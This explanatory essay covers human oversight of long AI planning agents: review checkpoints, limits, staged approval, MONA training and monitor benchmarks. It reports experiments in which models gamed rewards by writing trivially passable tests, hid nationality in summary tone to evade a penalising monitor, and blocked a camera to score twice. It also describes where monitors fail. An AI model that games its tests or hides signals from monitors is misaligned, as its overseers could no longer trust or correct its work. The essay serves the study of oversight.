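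Too many questions can also make review less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares an automated guard that refers five of a coding agent's actions a day to a person with one that refers 500. The second guard's routine requests use up the attention the person needs to catch the dangerous one, so the safest number of referrals is lower than the maximum. That result comes from modelling rather than a study of people, but it fits what happened with Anthropic's paid testers, who refused dangerous commands much less often after 50 requests.

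A strict limit on interruptions may therefore improve an agent's questions. In *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026), agents with such a limit took up less of users' attention than agents that could ask freely, and did better overall when the attention they used was counted against them. The simulated users knew their own preferences and gave them when asked, but a health board may not have decided how much it values an extra year of life at 80.

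### Reviewing choices by their consequences

More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the international consensus on AI safety that Singapore convened in 2026. They accept that people can't approve every action in a long chain, and recommend human decisions at defined points that depend on how risky, reversible and sensitive an action is. They would relax the requirements for agents that prove reliable. Singapore's own framework for AI agents lists high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and user-set boundaries as triggers for approval. The contributors to the consensus describe where practice is converging, which is weaker evidence than a trial showing that such checkpoints work.

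People can review an AI's choices by their consequences, whatever their level in the plan, much as the law on medical consent focuses on the risks that would matter to the patient. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends that designers match the form of oversight to the kind of action, including money transfers, deletions, changes to permissions and messages to outsiders. A person might preview a plan, confirm a single step, or interrupt the work.

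The review also has to come early enough to prevent harm. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, point out that asking a person after an irreversible act only notifies them. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) traces an action through seven stages, from permission to the chance to challenge it, and places the checkpoint before the consequence it guards against. For example, a company can restore its files after an agent makes a bad change, but it can't take back a public message the agent has sent.

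A checkpoint that looked only at kinds of action would probably miss the counting rule, as Anthropic's automated check would. The board could change the rule next year by editing one line, but that wouldn't bring back the people who die in the meantime because nursing was short of money. A checkpoint would catch the rule only if it tested whether the consequences were reversible, and someone would have to work out the consequences first.

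People outside the board also need a way to object. Zhu and Cai distinguish those who delegate work to an agent from those who bear the consequences, and say the second group needs its own channels for notice, complaint and remedy. This could help the region's 80-year-olds, who never approved the plan. But *When Agents Act Unwatched* notes that people can have a formal complaints process and still be unable to identify the action at fault. A man whose mother waited months for a nurse would probably complain about staffing, because he wouldn't know about the counting rule.

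### Limits that apply at every level

A board can also rule out some results in advance and leave the planner free within those limits. Suppose it requires at least £20 million of the £40 million budget to go to home nursing. Without that requirement, the plan could prevent 300 to 500 deaths a year, depending on how the planner divides the money. That one requirement halves the range, to between 400 and 500.

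The limit also makes the counting rule visible. With £20 million left for screening, the plan prevents 100 deaths before age 75, or 17% of them, which is short of the required quarter. The planner would have to use another count or go back to the board and explain why it couldn't meet the target.

Limits fail if they don't reach the lowest-level agents, which can happen when a program summarises a long run. *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) describes a design that stores a person's answers as standing decisions. The agent rereads them every time it wakes, and refers new decisions to the person only if they belong to a listed class. A standing decision about nursing could then remain available to the agent however many times the run is summarised.

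Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) describe the same approach in *MONA* for an AI that manages a data centre's workloads, where engineers set a safe range and let the program act freely inside it. They think this works mainly in well-understood settings, where people know which actions are risky and there are few ways to bring about a particular outcome. A health system is much less predictable. The planner could respect the limit but defeat its purpose by spending £20 million on nursing and assigning all the nurses to the healthiest patients over 75.

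### Approval in stages

If the board signs off only once, it has to know what it wants in advance, but people often find that out by watching a plan unfold. The same problem affects every arrangement that relies on a goal or a list of limits fixed at the start. Dewey likewise thought that people revise their ends while weighing the means.

Some practical evidence supports it too. Petridis and colleagues cite studies of people who hire online workers for small tasks. These people often begin with only a vague sense of what they need, and rewrite their instructions after seeing the first results, which are often wrong. For long projects, Petridis and colleagues recommend that an AI first produce a rough draft so users can work out what they want, then do a quick test run of the whole project to reveal hidden constraints, and then check in when it reaches a milestone or an ambiguity. They have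 not tested whether these steps improve results.

Approval in stages would give a health board several chances to learn. It could see a rough plan under each counting rule at the start, then results from one town before the service hired nurses or signed leases, and it could review the whole programme after a year. The best time to decide is just before options close, because changing the rule is expensive once several hundred people have jobs in screening.

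Waiting also does harm. Suppose the board needs three months to consult the public about which deaths to count. If the planner holds back the whole budget during that time, 75 to 125 people whom the programmes would have saved will die, depending on which plan the board chooses.

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) suggests reducing the harm from the delay by having the software trace which steps depend on the decision awaiting approval, suspend only those, and carry on with the rest. Both versions of the heart-disease plan spend at least £10 million on nursing and £10 million on screening, so the planner could start spending that money at once. Only the other £20 million has to wait, which reduces the deaths from the delay to between 25 and 75. A 10% chance of following the wrong rule for ten years means 200 expected deaths, so in this example the consultation is worth the wait.

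Each stage takes some of the board's attention, and more signatures don't guarantee more control. *AI Agents Under EU Law* cites a legal scholar's warning that the human overseer can become a "liability sponge", blamed for failures they could not realistically have prevented. A plan could also move £2 million a year from nursing to screening at each of ten reviews without any single step seeming worth a debate. The board would notice the pattern only if every review showed the total change since the first approval.

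### Choosing between complete plans

The planner could instead write several complete plans that make different trade-offs, for the board to compare. One might count deaths at all ages and spend mostly on nursing. Another might count years of life, which favours screening. A third might open evening clinics in the poorest districts and prevent fewer deaths overall. The board members would see that one plan saves more people and another saves younger people, without having to find the counting rule on page 212.

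They also wouldn't have to put a number on w, the value of preventing a death before 75 relative to a later one. In the example, a board's preference for the nursing plan over the screening plan implies that it thinks w is below 3, and the opposite preference implies that it thinks w is above 3.

Researchers have not yet tested this arrangement for long plans. In the closest existing practice, a few of Petridis and colleagues' participants told several AI agents to compete on the same problem because extra runs seemed nearly free. Running a planner repeatedly isn't enough, since agents tend to repeat the same approaches, so somebody has to tell the planner to produce plans that differ in who loses. The three plans may also share thousands of lower-level choices, which the board can't see by comparing the plans.

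### Training an agent on approval of each step

All these arrangements apply to a planner that already exists. Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed changing how developers train agents, so that an agent has less reason to make choices people wouldn't understand.

The method addresses reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want if they understood it. The hardest cases take several steps. For example, an agent might use an early step to weaken a test it will face later, and a person who checked each step separately might see nothing wrong.

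In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns at each step to choose the action that maximises

reward for this step + expected rewards from all later steps

Under Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, or MONA, it learns to maximise

reward for this step + the overseer's approval

The overseer bases approval on an estimate of how useful an action will be later, without waiting to see what happens. The agent still learns to make sensible preparations, but only those whose purpose the overseer can understand.

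Suppose a heart-disease planner must first choose a counting rule and then run the programme. An overseer gives the under-75 rule an approval of 0.6 and the all-ages rule 0.7. Because the records for younger patients are cleaner and the target is easier to hit, the under-75 rule later brings a reward of 0.9, compared with 0.7 for the other. Ordinary training teaches the planner to pick the under-75 rule, which has the higher total, 1.5 against 1.4. MONA teaches it to pick the all-ages rule, because the choice of rule gets no credit for later success. But if the overseer failed to notice that the under-75 rule excludes anyone, she might rate both rules at 0.7, and MONA would then favour neither.

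Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods in three small experiments, the first two with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash.

In the first experiment, the model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned one reward for writing correct tests, whether or not they covered the problem, and another for passing them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct tests so simple that bad code would pass. Its measured reward rose, but its code did badly on a separate set of high-quality tests. With MONA, its measured reward was lower, but its code was better. This experiment is the closest match to a planner that chooses the measure people will judge it by.

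In the second experiment, a model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary alone. In the invented data, nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. A second model penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the first model learned to hide the nationality in the tone of its summaries, for instance by describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. Its accuracy collapsed when the researchers swapped the nationalities. The model trained with MONA did about as well as possible without knowing the nationality.

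In the third, a program in a simple grid world earned a point for pushing a box into a hole, and a camera ended the game when it saw the box go in. Programs that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera with one box and score twice. The MONA program pushed one box in and stopped.

The method works only if the approver judges the plan rather than its results. When the researchers based approval in the loan task on the decisions a fixed copy of the model then made, the hidden nationality signals came back.

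MONA gives up some performance, because an agent that learns only strategies its overseer can follow will miss brilliant ones that are beyond the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that baffled experts at first but turned out to be excellent. They don't recommend MONA for current systems, and advise developers to improve their monitoring first. MONA also can't prevent reward hacking within a single step, such as writing code that prints the expected answers, so each step has to be small enough for someone to judge.

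Other developers are also moving towards feedback on individual steps, because they learn less from a single pass or fail as tasks get longer. Chen and colleagues found this trend across 1,547 papers on long-running agents. They warn that the feedback used in training and the tests used afterwards may rely on the same assumptions about what counts as progress.

MONA helps with the two-hour limit on review mainly because people give most of their approval during training, when the limit doesn't apply. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that a developer could even commission a research project to judge an important step. But the overseers during training would be the developer's staff or contractors, so the planner would learn their view of which deaths to count rather than the board's.

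### Monitors that point out consequential choices

A second AI system could read everything the planner does and point out the choices that deserve a person's attention. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* introduced AgentMonBench, a benchmark for such monitors, in October 2026. It uses software projects and has three tests of 100 examples each.

In the SpecGAP test, the researchers deleted a total of 484 requirements from documents describing programs. The monitor had to find the rules that each program followed but its document no longer mentioned. In SilentSwap, they left the document intact and changed five behaviours in each program that its existing tests didn't catch. For example, a changed program might accept an answer with a similar meaning where the document required an exact match. FeedbackTrace used real sessions in which a user had later objected to something a coding agent did.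 The monitor saw the record up to that point and had to identify the one decision that most needed the user's confirmation.

The table shows how well eight models, acting as monitors, identified the missing rules, the changed behaviours and the disputed decisions, on a scale from 0 to 100. Two other language models graded the answers. Every monitor received the records as a graph that grouped related evidence, which raised 21 of the 24 scores compared with the raw records.

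| Monitor | SpecGAP | SilentSwap | FeedbackTrace |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 32.6 | 28.8 | 48.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 39.2 | 60.3 | 50.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50.5 | 59.8 | 49.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 33.1 | 26.8 | 48.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 37.2 | 15.5 | 48.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 21.8 | 16.0 | 28.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 55.8 | 73.0 | 50.5 |
| GLM-5.3 | 52.6 | 71.0 | 51.8 |

On FeedbackTrace, Luna, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 each failed to identify or fully explain 55 to 59 of the 100 decisions according to one grader, and 65 or 66 according to the other. The monitor had the relevant evidence in every one of those cases, so giving it more to read wouldn't have helped. On SpecGAP, the three models missed between 53% and 78% of the deleted requirements, depending on the model and the grader.

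FeedbackTrace may understate how well the monitors perform. A monitor could flag only one decision per session, and it was marked wrong if it flagged a different decision that also mattered. The benchmark also didn't include GPT-6 Astra, which kept to its goal and plan perfectly in the game-building study.

False alarms are another problem, because they use up the attention that monitors are meant to save. The researchers mixed 50 sessions that contained a decision worth raising with 50 that didn't. Luna flagged 94% of the sessions with such a decision, but also 84% of those without one. GLM-5.3 was far more selective, flagging 54% and 16%.

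Those rates would be a problem in a long plan. Suppose that 100 of the 19,531 choices are decisive, and that GLM-5.3 judges single choices as well as it judged whole sessions, which is a rough guess. It would flag 54 of the decisive choices and about 3,100 others, and the board would need 26 hours to review them all. In two hours, the board could review 240 flagged choices, about four of them decisive. If it reviewed 240 choices at random instead, about one would be decisive, so the monitor would be a modest improvement. The board would do better if the monitor could rank its warnings by importance.

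Monitors can work well when the ambiguity is obvious. In one of five demonstrations, a coding agent had to choose the "best-performing" setting for a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories. One setting was right 80% of the time but found only a third of the cases the classifier was looking for, and the other was right 70% of the time and found all of them. Without the review tool, the agent picked the first setting and mentioned its assumption afterwards. With it, the agent asked the user, who also picked the first, so the result was the same but the user had made the tradeoff. The researchers ran each demonstration only once with the tool and once without it.

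### Who decides what people see?

Someone has to select which choices reach the board, and whoever does so is also choosing ends. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) describes three sources of requests for human review. The people who write the application's specification can decide in advance that certain actions need review. An agent can ask for review when it is uncertain, and the orchestrator, a program that coordinates the agents, can ask when it detects unusual behaviour or rising costs. An agent's request goes first to the orchestrator, which decides whether to pass it on.

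Suppose an agent in the heart-disease plan asks which deaths to count, and the orchestrator treats the question as technical and answers it. The orchestrator has then decided that the difference between the old and the middle-aged isn't important enough to take to the board, which is a judgment about ends. A designer who lists the actions that need approval, or a monitor that ranks warnings, makes the same kind of judgment. The original problem seems to recur in deciding which choices reach people, and adding a second monitor to check the first would only move that decision to the second monitor.

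One reply is that the problem gets smaller each time it moves up a level. A board can't read 19,531 choices, but it can write a rule for which ones to review, such as "show us any choice that moves more than £1 million a year between groups of people". The members could debate that rule and reuse it for every later plan. They would still have to say which groups they meant, because a planner that compared rich and poor districts and never age groups could follow the rule without showing them the under-75 count. But which groups to compare is a question about fairness, and board members are better equipped to answer that than questions about screening intervals.

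The board could also check the selection by looking at a random sample of the choices it leaves out. Suppose 5% of these hidden choices lean a way the board would reject, perhaps because the planner always picks whatever is easiest to record. If the members look at 60 hidden choices, which takes half an hour, they have a 95% chance of seeing at least one that leans this way. Sampling can reveal a common lean like this, but it would almost certainly miss a single decisive rule, because 60 choices out of 19,531 have only a 0.3% chance of including it.

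FeedbackTrace suggests another way to limit the designers' influence. Its targets came from real users' objections, so users determined which decisions were worth raising. A health service could train its monitors on a similar record of complaints, appeals and past board debates. However, people object only to what they notice, so the record would contain many complaints about clinic hours and few about counting rules.

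Finally, the board could share the power to select. It might reserve 200 of its 240 places for choices that the planner or a monitor puts forward, and let outside groups fill the other 40 with their own questions. A charity for older people would probably begin by asking how the plan treats patients over 80, which would soon lead it to the counting rule. People with no organisation to speak for them, such as those who can't take a morning off work, would still depend on someone else to ask.
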